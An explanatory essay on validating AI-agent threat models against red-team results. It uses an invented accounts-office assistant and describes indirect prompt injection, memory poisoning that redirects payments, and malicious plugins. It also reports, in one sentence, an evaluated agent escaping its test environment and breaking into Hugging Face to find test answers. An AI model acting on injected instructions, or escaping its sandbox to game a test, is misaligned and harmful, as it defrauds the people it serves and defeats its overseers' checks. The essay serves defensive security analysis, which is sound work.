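# Validating threat models for AI agents against red-team and security test results

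## What a threat model and a red-team evaluation each claim

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, program code or a payment system. A threat model for an agent is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and which attacks matter most. A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs attack the system, with its owner's permission, to see which attacks succeed. Software companies did both long before agents existed, usually starting with the threat model. It is based on diagrams and judgment and is sometimes written before the system is built, while the test requires a system to attack.

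The owner then has a ranking of attacks and a set of results, and wants to know whether the results support the ranking. This takes some care because the ranking is a claim about attacks in the world, while the results show what certain attackers achieved against one version of the agent under set conditions.

### An assistant for an accounts office

In an invented example, a company gives its accounts office an AI assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads the office's incoming email, opens suppliers' websites to check prices and bank details, and keeps notes in a memory that lasts between sessions. It uses plugins (add-on tools from other companies), including one that reads scanned invoices. It can also pay an invoice, but only after someone in the office clicks to approve the payment.

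Most of what this assistant reads comes from outsiders. Ordinary accounting software keeps its instructions separate from its data, so it doesn't treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction. A language model receives both as text in one sequence, so it may follow a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction.

### The parts of a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, lists four questions that teams usually work through in order: what they are building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether they did the job well enough. Red-team results are evidence on the last question.

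Threat modeling starts with a description of the system. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* begins with the system's purpose and its assets, the things of value in it. Here the assets include the money in the company's account, the suppliers' bank details, the contents of the mailbox and the suppliers' trust. The team then draws how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. Emails from strangers, suppliers' web pages and plugin output all cross a trust boundary when the assistant reads them. It is easy to overlook that a note in the assistant's own memory in effect crosses one too, if the assistant based the note on an earlier email.

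A threat model also describes the attackers and their access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An outsider can only put text where the assistant will read it, a dishonest clerk has a legitimate login, and a supply-chain attacker has compromised an upstream supplier, such as the firm that makes the invoice plugin. Knowledge ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs to having full access to the model. The goal may be to steal data, change what the agent does or stop it working, and the attacker may send one email or keep trying for months. An attack that is easy for someone who has compromised the plugin firm may be impossible for an outsider, so an entry such as "someone diverts a payment" also needs to specify the attacker and their access.

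Microsoft advises that a usable threat model entry should identify the attacker, the preconditions, the attacker's actions and the consequences for the assets. An entry for the accounts office might describe a fraudster who can email the office and knows that it owes a supplier money. The fraudster sends a message that leads the assistant to replace the supplier's bank details, and the next approved payment goes to the fraudster.

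The main defence against this is the approval click, which rests on the assumption that the clerk looks at the payment before approving it. *Threat modeling in practice*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes such assumptions in the threat model document so that the team can challenge them later. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives good reason to challenge this one. In it, the company's red team reviews twelve months of attacks on deployed agents and reports that human approval was the weakness it exploited most consistently. Approvers grew tired of clicking, or the harmful action came in small steps, none of which clearly called for review.

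Many teams go through their diagram with STRIDE to avoid missing whole kinds of threat. STRIDE is a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing (a false identity), tampering, repudiation (denying what one did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It doesn't rank the threats, so *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, pairs its STRIDE entries with a severity score. Teams rank threats in a separate step, using one of several scoring methods to weigh how probable each attack is and how much harm it would do.

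### Attacks through what the agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the accounts office one. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does so and returns an ordinary-looking summary. Users tend to look only at the final answer, and the agent's logs are long, so the user may never find out why the deadline was missed.

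Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later tasks. Suppose an email falsely claims that a supplier has changed banks. The assistant saves the new account number in its notes, and the clerk deletes the email. Three weeks later, the assistant uses that number to fill in a payment. The office trusts the assistant's notes, and the hostile email is no longer there to catch. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) studies this route, in which corrupted inputs arrive through the agent's tools and the agent saves them during normal work.

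The evidence on how hard it is to poison an agent's memory is mixed. *When Agents Remember Too Much* criticises one earlier attack because it worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple filter for duplicates would stop. Microsoft's red team reports that one successful injection is enough to plant an instruction in memory, and that the agent then carries it into later sessions by itself. Both may well be right, because memory systems differ. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five of them on 155 long tasks spread over several sessions and found that all five were susceptible, but that the effects on later behaviour varied widely. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points to one likely reason: storing and retrieving eagerly helps an agent with long tasks but also gives an attacker more openings. The same study found that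 existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. The accounts office therefore needs to base its estimate for memory poisoning on the memory system it bought, not on agents in general.

Plugins give an attacker another way to attack an agent. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP's list of agent risks includes compromised tools and plugins, along with hijacked goals and poisoned memory. The model reads each plugin's plain-language description, so a hostile description can change the agent's behaviour without any change to its code.

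### What a red team does

A red team takes an attack from the threat model or devises a new one, tries it on the agent, revises it if it fails, and records what happened. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) offers a useful format for passing attacks from the threat model to the red team, called the "threat snapshot". It describes the agent at one moment, including the model's full input, and the attack that might arrive then. A longer attack becomes a chain of snapshots. The bank-details fraud needs at least three, one each for when the assistant reads the email, saves the note, and later drafts the payment. The clerk's approval comes next, and a test of the language model alone would not cover it.

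Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week red-teaming competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. By these criteria, 8,648 attacks succeeded, including some against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The makers of both have since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

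The success rates depend on the test conditions, some of which helped the attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to provoke, which a fraudster writing to the accounts office would have to find out. But each attack had only a single turn, so participants could not build on the agent's answer. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how frequent attacks are in the real world. It is not a strict bound, since a more skilled attacker might have done better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between such success rates are between unlike things, which is a good reason to always quote the rate with its conditions.

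### Being tried and succeeding

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates "likelihood" into two probabilities. An organisation first assesses how likely someone is to start the attack within a stated period, based on attackers' intent, capability and choice of targets. It then assesses how likely the attack is to do harm once started, and combines the two.

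Red-team results can help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed once someone attempts it. They provide little evidence about how likely an attempt is, because a red team is hired to attack. The 272,000 attempts in the competition reflect its $40,000 prize pool and can't be used to predict how many criminals will write to an accounts office next year.

The expected number of successful attacks depends on how many are attempted as well as on the success rate measured in a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a test puts the chance of success at 2% for each hostile email. If ten such emails arrive in a year, the office should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If a thousand arrive, it should expect twenty a year. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* (FAIR is a method for expressing risk in numbers) points out that a loss can therefore never be more likely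 than the attack that causes it, and criticizes one of NIST's tables for breaking that rule.

Evidence about attempted attacks has to come from observing attackers. Google did this for the public web by searching an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants, or notices meant to keep AI systems away. The few aimed at stealing data were crude, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers the smaller part of the accounts office's exposure because the search looked for known patterns on web pages, while strangers mostly contact the office by email.

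The two probabilities are not independent, so a test provides a little information about attempts. Google's team expects attackers to weigh cost against benefit, so a published test showing that an attack is cheap and reliable may lead to more attempts. Defences can also affect attempts. NIST describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a defence by changing their timing, target, resources or method. If the office blocks one route, attempts on another may rise, which a test of either route would not have shown.

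### Four possible outcomes

Set the ranking beside the results and each tested attack falls into one of four groups.

Some attacks that threat models rank high also succeed in tests. Microsoft's list of agent failures, first published in April 2025 largely as a forecast, included memory poisoning and injection through outside content. Over the next year, red teams found both frequently, often in combination. These findings support the forecast about the attacks' chance of success, but the ranking may still be wrong about how often attackers try them or how much harm they cause.

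An attack may instead rank high in the threat model and fail in the red-team evaluation. The defence may be good, the red team may have been weak, or the ranking may have been based on evidence gathered under easy conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises the last possibility about an earlier study, which reported planting its content over 95% of the time and completing the full attack over 70% of the time on most datasets, largely in idealised settings. A team that based its estimate on those numbers could easily see the attack fail against its own agent.

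Some attacks work even though the threat model ranked them low or left them out. A low rank is not always a mistake, since the team may have known the attack would work but expected that nobody would try it or that it would do little harm. If the attack was left out, the team made no estimate that could be wrong. Microsoft added seven categories to its list after the year of testing, including attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, which had no real precedent in the first version. A threat model can also leave out attackers. In 2026 an AI agent under evaluation at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that threat models should now list such agents as possible adversaries, since no human had directed the attack.

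The last group is attacks that rank low and fail. These failures are at best weak confirmation of the ranking, because teams spend little effort on attacks they think unimportant, and an attack that fails a handful of times may still work one time in fifty. If the team ranked an attack low because it believed nobody would try it, the failure is irrelevant to the ranking. An attack that nobody tested belongs in none of the four groups, even though the results show no successes for it.

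## Ranking attacks by likelihood and consequence

An attack's rank depends on how the team scores it. Common methods range from a coloured grid to an estimate in dollars, and they differ mainly in how precisely the team must state likelihood and harm.

Suppose the accounts office's threat model lists six attacks. For each one, the team has estimated the chance that a campaign succeeds and the loss if it does. A campaign is a fixed number of attempts by one attacker, with stated access, against a fresh copy of the assistant.

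| Attack | Chance of success per campaign | Loss if it succeeds ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Memory poisoning that redirects payments | 0.60 | 500 |
| B. Injected email that makes the assistant send out a file | 0.50 | 200 |
| C. Malicious plugin | 0.20 | 400 |
| D. Misleading the person who approves payments | 0.10 | 500 |
| E. Hidden text on a web page | 0.30 | 100 |
| F. Disclosure of the assistant's tools and instructions | 0.80 | 10 |

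These numbers are invented. The team assumes that attackers are equally likely to try each of the six, so "likelihood" in this example means the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side, for example from "rare" to "certain", and categories of harm along the other. The team puts each attack in a cell, and the cell's label ("low", "medium", "high") is the attack's rating. The US Department of Defense included a risk matrix in a safety standard in 1984, and the method has since spread to fields including aviation, drug manufacturing and computer security.

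The main advantage of a risk matrix is that people can fill it in using only what they know. A clerk and a security engineer can complete one together in an afternoon, without having to agree whether an attack has a 30% or a 40% chance of success.

Numbering the categories and multiplying them causes problems because the categories are ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the numbers don't measure how much worse. For example, the office might reasonably score likelihood from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, with 1 for anything up to 20% and 5 for anything above 80%. It might score losses in tenfold steps, with 1 for less than $1,000, 2 from $1,000, 3 from $10,000, 4 from $100,000 and 5 from $1 million.

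Attack D, misleading the approver, then scores 1 × 4 = 4, while attack F, disclosure, scores 4 × 3 = 12. These scores rank the two attacks in the wrong order. Over a hundred campaigns of each, D would succeed about ten times and cost $5 million in total, while F would succeed about eighty times and cost $800,000.

This happens because D's loss is fifty times F's, but their loss scores are 4 and 3, so multiplying by the scores hides most of the difference. The team could just as well have labelled the five loss bands 1, 2, 3, 30 and 300, since an ordinal scale only has to put the losses in the right order. D would then score 30 and F would still score 12. The ranking doesn't mean much, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

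The same scales give A and B a score of 12 each, so the attack with the largest average loss ties with F, which has the smallest. F's loss of $10,000 lies exactly on the boundary between two loss bands, so the tie depends on a choice that people are unlikely to debate. If the office put boundary values in the lower band, F's score would drop to 8.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel made the general point in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014) that the ranking depends on the design of the matrix, including the size of its bins. Tony Cox had argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, perhaps under a tenth. He also showed that where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random ones. D and F are such a pair.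 A matrix is still fine for a first sort if nobody does arithmetic on it.

### DREAD

DREAD is more detailed. The team rates each attack from 1 to 10 on the five factors that give the method its name (damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability), then adds the ratings for a total between 5 and 50.

DREAD can be useful because it splits the vague question of how serious a threat is into five narrower ones. Two people who disagree about whether memory poisoning is a "high" risk may agree on the damage and differ only on how reliably an attacker could repeat it, which they can check.

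Adding the ratings brings back the problem with ordinal scales in another form. Suppose the office rates A at 9 for damage, 6 for reproducibility, 7 for exploitability, 3 for affected users and 5 for discoverability, a total of 30. It rates F at 2, 9, 9, 2 and 9, a total of 31. F ranks above A because three of the five ratings concern how easy the attack is, and F's high ratings there make up for its low damage rating. An attack with the lowest possible damage rating can still score 41 out of 50. If the team instead multiplied probability by loss, an attack that caused no loss would score zero, however easy it was.

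### CVSS and its extension for agents

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the security industry's standard for rating software flaws. An analyst categorizes a flaw by several properties, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something first. A published formula converts the categories into a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 or above is Critical.

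Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. In version 3, the part of the score that reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each term on the right is a decimal that stands for a category, so the result comes from four choices among a few words, even though it looks like a measurement.

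CVSS has the advantage of public, shared definitions. When firms score the same flaw differently, they can find the category on which they disagree. Scores differ fairly often. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users, led by Wunder, in which ratings differed between evaluators and even for the same evaluator over time.

CVSS was designed to score flaws in conventional software. OWASP's AIVSS, now at version 0.8, extends it to agents on the premise that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more harmful. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is worse in an agent that can also read the data, interpret it and email it to someone.

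The analyst starts from the score in CVSS version 4, which has separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems it can reach. The analyst then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. They include whether it acts without a person's approval, how powerful its tools are, whether its memory lasts between sessions and how hard its decisions are to trace. The sum of the ten determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to close:

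uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has validated.

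One of OWASP's worked examples is a memory attack. A disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the database from which a public relations agent draws its context, and the agent leaks internal company data. The attack's CVSS score is 5.8 (Medium). The agent scores 1 on six factors, including autonomy and lasting memory, 0.5 on three and 0 on one, for a total of 7.5 out of 10. The uplift to the CVSS score is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06. With weak defences, the AIVSS score is 8.9, just short of Critical. Strong defences would reduce it to 5.9.

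Attack A is similar, but its score would have to start from a different CVSS assessment. The fraudster needs no privileges, which raises the CVSS score, but a clerk has to click, which lowers it. The calculation would not include the $500,000. CVSS rates harm to a system's integrity as none, low or high, so a fraudulent payment of $5,000 could get the same rating.

AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to fix. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal over a long conversation. The attack scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or how long it keeps memories, because most of the score comes from what the agent can do and patching the flaw would change little.

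OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It advises teams not to average scores, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. This is good advice, but it would sort OWASP's ten worked examples into only two groups, with seven Critical and three High.

When all the attacks are on one agent, AIVSS changes their CVSS order only if the analyst marks the factors or multipliers differently from attack to attack. If the accounts office gave its six attacks the same factor sum and the same two multipliers, the formula would narrow the range of the CVSS scores but keep their order. OWASP varies the marks in its examples, giving lasting memory 1 for the poisoned database and 0 for a deepfake call. The new order then depends on those marks, and so far there is little evidence about whether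 they are right. OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong defences provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

### How well severity has predicted exploitation

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared the CVSS scores of about 192,000 published flaws with attacks reported by security firms' sensors in December 2022. A company that fixed every flaw scoring 7 or more would have fixed 82.1% of the flaws that attackers targeted that month, but it would have had to fix 58.1% of all published flaws. Fixing 58% at random would have covered about 58% of the targeted flaws, so CVSS scores gave some information about which flaws attackers would target, but not much.

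*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites a similar finding even for the exploitability part of the score. At best, about 19% of the flaws it flagged as likely targets were ever exploited.

*Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the CVSS base score describes properties of a flaw and gives no probability that it will be exploited over any period. Companies make the mistake of treating the score as a forecast of attacks, which it isn't meant to be, whenever they fix flaws in order of severity.

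The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that probability from data. The version that Jacobs and colleagues describe is a machine-learning model that gives each flaw a probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. Its 1,477 inputs include the flaw's age, its vendor, online mentions and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. The model learned which inputs go with later attacks using a year of data ending in October 2022. In the December 2022 comparison, the EPSS fix list covered the same 82% of targeted flaws while including only 7.3% of all flaws.

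Newer versions have kept most of this advantage. Empirical Security, which now produces the scores, reported in *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) that fixing every flaw rated CVSS 7 or above meant fixing 50.7% of all flaws to catch 74.6% of the exploited ones. Choosing flaws by EPSS caught roughly as many by fixing 6%. About 6% of the fixes chosen by CVSS went to flaws with recorded exploitation, compared with 47% of those chosen by EPSS. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1.

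All these comparisons come from people who build EPSS. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), an independent test, was less favourable. It checked the earlier EPSS scores of the 1,226 flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% before they entered the catalogue, and 22.4% had no score by then. In a separate set of 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 had been exploited. CVSS rated 12 of those at 7 or higher, while EPSS put nine below 10% and had no score for three.

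The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Most of the exploited flaws had high CVSS scores partly because so many flaws do. When Koscinski and colleagues ranked the 600 flaws by CVSS score, ties expanded the top 20 to 198. A forecast can also be accurate without ever exceeding 50%. If a hundred flaws each have a 10% chance of exploitation, about ten will be exploited, and all ten will have been scored at 10%. Still, the independent result shows that EPSS seldom gives a particular flaw a high score before it is exploited, so a company that waited for a score above 50% would fail to act on most flaws in time.

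The two tests also used different definitions of exploitation. The catalogue is a selective list, whereas Jacobs and colleagues counted any recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. EPSS is therefore mostly evidence of what attackers try, and red-team results can't provide that evidence. The choice of data also affects the probabilities. Empirical Security's post *EPSS* suggests that the scores shifted in version 4 probably because the company added malware activity to its records of exploitation.

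The accounts office can use EPSS to score a catalogued software flaw in its invoice plugin. EPSS has no score for the assistant's tendency to treat emails about bank details as genuine, because that is not in the public catalogue of flaws. Nobody has the years of records needed to build an equivalent for attacks on agents. A member of the EPSS working group also objected to the model itself, in documentation from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. The member wrote that the prediction process was opaque even to members and that the supply of donated data behind it could end.

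The history of CVSS is a reason to be cautious about rankings of attacks on agents. Experts designed CVSS carefully and the industry adopted it, but it still turned out to be a weak guide to which flaws attackers would use. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and has no comparable record of outcomes.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss if it succeeds. For a whole year, the team also multiplies by the number of campaigns it expects:

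expected yearly loss = campaigns per year × chance that a campaign succeeds × loss per success

These are quantities with units, so arithmetic on them is meaningful. A loss of $500,000 is fifty times a loss of $10,000, and doubling the chance of success doubles the average cost. The team can add the results and compare them with the price of a defence. For example, if the office expects one such campaign a year and a $40,000 change to the memory system would halve A's chance of success, the change would save $150,000 a year on average.

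A numerical probability is easier to check than the word "likely", though both are guesses. The usual objection to numbers is that nobody knows the inputs. The team has no good way to tell 0.60 from 0.50 at the start, and writing down a number may give a guess more authority than it deserves. A more serious weakness is that an average hides the size of the worst case. D has an expected loss of only $50,000 per campaign, but if it succeeds the company loses $500,000, the same as for A. A company that couldn't survive that loss should care about D more than its average suggests, so it makes sense to keep the probability and the loss next to their product.

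### Attacks with several steps

Attack A succeeds only if the assistant saves the false bank details, uses them in a later payment and gets the clerk's approval. The team needs one probability for the whole chain, which is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two.

Suppose the assistant saves the false details in 80 out of 100 campaigns. It uses them to draft a payment in 75 of those 80, and the clerk approves the payment in 60 of those 75. The conditional probabilities are 0.80, about 0.94 and 0.80, and their product is the 0.60 in the table.

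A team can easily overlook the "given that" condition when estimating a step's probability. Suppose the office knows from experience that its clerks approve only 25% of payments with false bank details, and that most such payments have come from forged invoices. A team that used this figure for the last step would get 0.80 × 0.94 × 0.25, or about 0.19. A's expected loss would fall from $300,000 to about $94,000, and B would rank first with $100,000.

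The 25% figure is accurate, but it doesn't apply after a successful poisoning. Clerks catch forged invoices by comparing the bank details on them with those in the assistant's notes. Once the notes have been poisoned, they contain the fraudster's account number, so the details match. The first step therefore makes the last one easier, and a calculation that treats the steps as independent doesn't account for this.

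Different defences can fail on the same attacks. Suppose the office tests an email filter and the model separately on the same hostile messages, and each stops 90% of them. Only 1% would get past both if their failures are unrelated, but 10% would if the model fails to stop exactly those messages that the filter lets through.

By contrast, treating related events as independent can overstate the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose a plugin has two flaws, each with a 10% chance of exploitation this month. If the two are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If attackers who use one always use the other, the chance is only 10%. Anyone who adds up EPSS scores across a company's machines faces this problem.

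Converting a probability to a longer period requires a similar assumption. To turn a 30-day EPSS score into a yearly one, Hellsten and colleagues compute the chance that no exploitation occurs in any of the year's 30-day periods and subtract it from 1. A 30-day score of 2% becomes about 22% for the year. Assuming a constant score is naive, as they say, because one published exploit can change the odds overnight. The calculation is still better than comparing a monthly figure for one attack with a yearly figure for another.

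### The accounts office's six predictions

Multiplying the two columns of the first table gives the office its ranking. The scores from the risk matrix are alongside for comparison.

| Attack | Expected loss per campaign ($ thousands) | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Memory poisoning | 300 | 12 |
| B. Injected email | 100 | 12 |
| C. Malicious plugin | 80 | 4 |
| D. Misleading the approver | 50 | 4 |
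| E. Hidden web text | 30 | 8 |
| F. Disclosure | 8 | 12 |

A's first place is much firmer than the order of B and C. A would stay first unless its chance of success were below 0.20, a third of the estimate. C would tie with B if C's chance of success were 0.25 instead of 0.20. Few teams could defend a difference of five percentage points before testing, so the office should regard second and third place as undecided.

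The ranking also depends on the assumption that attackers are equally likely to try all six attacks, which is probably false. Anyone can send the office an email, while attack C requires making a malicious plugin that the office installs or compromising the firm behind one it already uses. If attackers ran more than three campaigns of type B for every one of type A, B would cost the office more than A over a year, even if every number in the table were correct. The assumption is still useful because it limits the ranking to the two things the office has estimated, one of which a red team can test directly.

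F comes last because the $10,000 covers only the direct harm of an outsider learning which tools the assistant has and what instructions it follows, not what an attacker could do with this knowledge afterwards. If the knowledge raised an attacker's success rate at memory poisoning from 60% to 70%, the expected loss from A would rise by $50,000. Since F succeeds in 80% of campaigns, its share of the later harm would be $40,000, and its total would rise from $8,000 to $48,000, above E and just below D. The team would have to count the $40,000 under either F or A, but not both. The office's current estimates leave it out.

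## Turning the ranking into predictions a test can contradict

Many threat models would record the office's first attack as "memory poisoning: high risk", which no test result could contradict. If the red team diverted a payment in only 3 of 100 campaigns, the people who wrote the threat model could reply that "high" referred to the size of the loss, or that a real fraudster would have tried harder. The 0.60 in the office's table is more specific, but they could still give the same replies because the table doesn't state who is attacking, how often they may try or what counts as success.

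### A written prediction

The office can fix this by writing the conditions next to the number. For attack A, the entry might be:

| Part | Prediction for attack A |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | An outsider who can email the office and knows which supplier it owes money |
| Goal | A payment to an account the attacker controls |
| Budget | Up to ten emails in one week, followed by three weeks of normal office work |
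| Agent version | The assistant as installed, with its model, instructions, plugins and memory settings frozen |
| Defences | The usual email filter, and a clerk who approves each payment |
| Success | The test copy of the payment system records an approved payment to the attacker's account within the four weeks |
| Probability | 0.60 per campaign |

Changing any line, such as the budget, could change the probability. If each email had an independent 9% chance of working, at least one email in a campaign of ten would work about 61% of the time. Forecasts of 0.60 per campaign and 0.09 per email could therefore describe the same attack. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on measurement in agent security tests, makes the general point that the unit counted, the place where the attack enters and the definition of the outcome all have to match the claim.

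The office should also write down which results would change its mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires reports to state, at a minimum, what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusions. For attack A, the office should do this separately for the forecast 0.60 chance of success and the first-place rank. If the true chance were 0.60, a result of 35 successes in 100 independent campaigns would almost never happen, so it would contradict the forecast. But A would still rank first, since 0.35 is well above 0.20, the point below which it would lose its place. Separating the two conclusions beforehand could prevent a long argument about whether 35 successes supported the threat model.

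### The probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal version of such a prediction. Their subject is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. They define a probabilistic threat model as three components:

M = (s, D, C)

The success criterion s takes a request and the model's response, and returns 1 if the response counts as the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise. The goal distribution D describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each. The conditions C cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

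These, together with a rule for how many tries count as one attack, define the probability that an attack succeeds, by criterion s, on a goal drawn from D under conditions C. The threat model's claim is about this probability. A red team's success rate is an estimate of it, and the estimate can be poor even with thousands of attempts.

One reason is that testers never have s itself. Chouldechova and colleagues call it an "oracle", and in practice a person or a program (the "judge") stands in for it. Testers also use a finite set of requests in place of D, and that set may not match D. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests under political activities in an earlier study's list of requests meant to violate AI companies' policies. Only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate above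 80% in this category, even though answering a permitted question isn't a failure by the model.

The accounts office could make the same mistake by counting a campaign as a success whenever the assistant repeats a false account number in a summary. This error is easy to provoke, but it costs the office nothing unless a payment follows.

### What an agent adds

For a jailbreak, the harm is in the text of the response, so s only has to look at the text. An agent can do serious harm and then send a polite, accurate reply, so s has to look beyond the text. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of success. An attack can change the model's response, the agent's internal process (its goal, stored state, plan or choice of action), or, verifiably, the outside system. In attack A, these would be a summary with the wrong account number,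 a draft payment to the fraudster, and an approved payment. Only the approved payment causes the $500,000 loss, so the prediction has to use the third level. Checking the outside system takes extra work, but a payment record is much easier to judge than whether a paragraph is harmful.

D also has to cover the tasks users give the assistant, because a poisoned note does nothing until a task calls for it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages over the document that carries the attack, the false memory the attacker wants to plant, and the user's later request. In its tests with planted memories meant to change an agent's actions, a separate memory manager retrieved the memories for 94–98% of related requests but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. The office's 0.60 is thus partly a forecast of whether anyone there will pay that supplier during the four weeks,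 since the attack can't succeed otherwise.

The conditions C need the most added detail. The tester has to record the agent's permissions, the versions of its tools, the contents of its memory at the start and the state of the systems around it. Baek and colleagues note that the same model with the same prompt can behave differently if the memory or a tool's response changes. The tester also has to record the setup the model runs in, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored planted memories nearly every time in a setup modelled on OpenAI's assistant, but less often in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

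The agent's memory at the start of the test needs particular care. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* hypothesises that an attack becomes less effective as the agent accumulates correct memories on the same subject. The office's assistant has years of correct bank details for its regular suppliers, so if the red team tests a copy with an empty memory, that copy may be an easier target than the one in the prediction.

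### Predicting each step

If a single probability for the whole attack turns out wrong, it doesn't show which step was misjudged. The office has already split attack A into storing the false details, using them and getting the payment approved. For testing, it helps to split the second step into finding the stored note and acting on it, because an assistant may not find the note, or may find it and ignore it.

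| Step | Predicted campaigns | Chance, given the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the false details | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |
| It retrieves them when preparing a payment | 78 of 80 | 0.975 |
| It puts them in the draft payment | 75 of 78 | 0.96 |
| The clerk approves the payment | 60 of 75 | 0.80 |

Suppose the test then diverts no payments. If the assistant never stored the details, the memory system blocked the attack. If the assistant drafted 75 fraudulent payments and the clerks stopped every one, the office is relying entirely on its clerks, and the attack may succeed when two of them are on holiday.

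Results from Pulipaka and colleagues show how measuring each step of an attack can help explain why models differ. On related requests, complete attacks aimed at the agent's actions succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. Retrieval explained little of this range, since it varied by only four points. When given a poisoned memory, all the models acted on it between 60% and 89% of the time. The large difference was in storage. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of these false memories and GPT-5.4 stored 97%. Someone who saw only the 3% might have concluded that the most resistant model could handle a poisoned memory, when it had mostly avoided storing one.

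The later steps are hard to measure if the first one rarely succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the action-related memories, too few to learn much from. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore tested the later steps separately, on an equal number of planted memories for each model, and also reported success rates for the complete attack.

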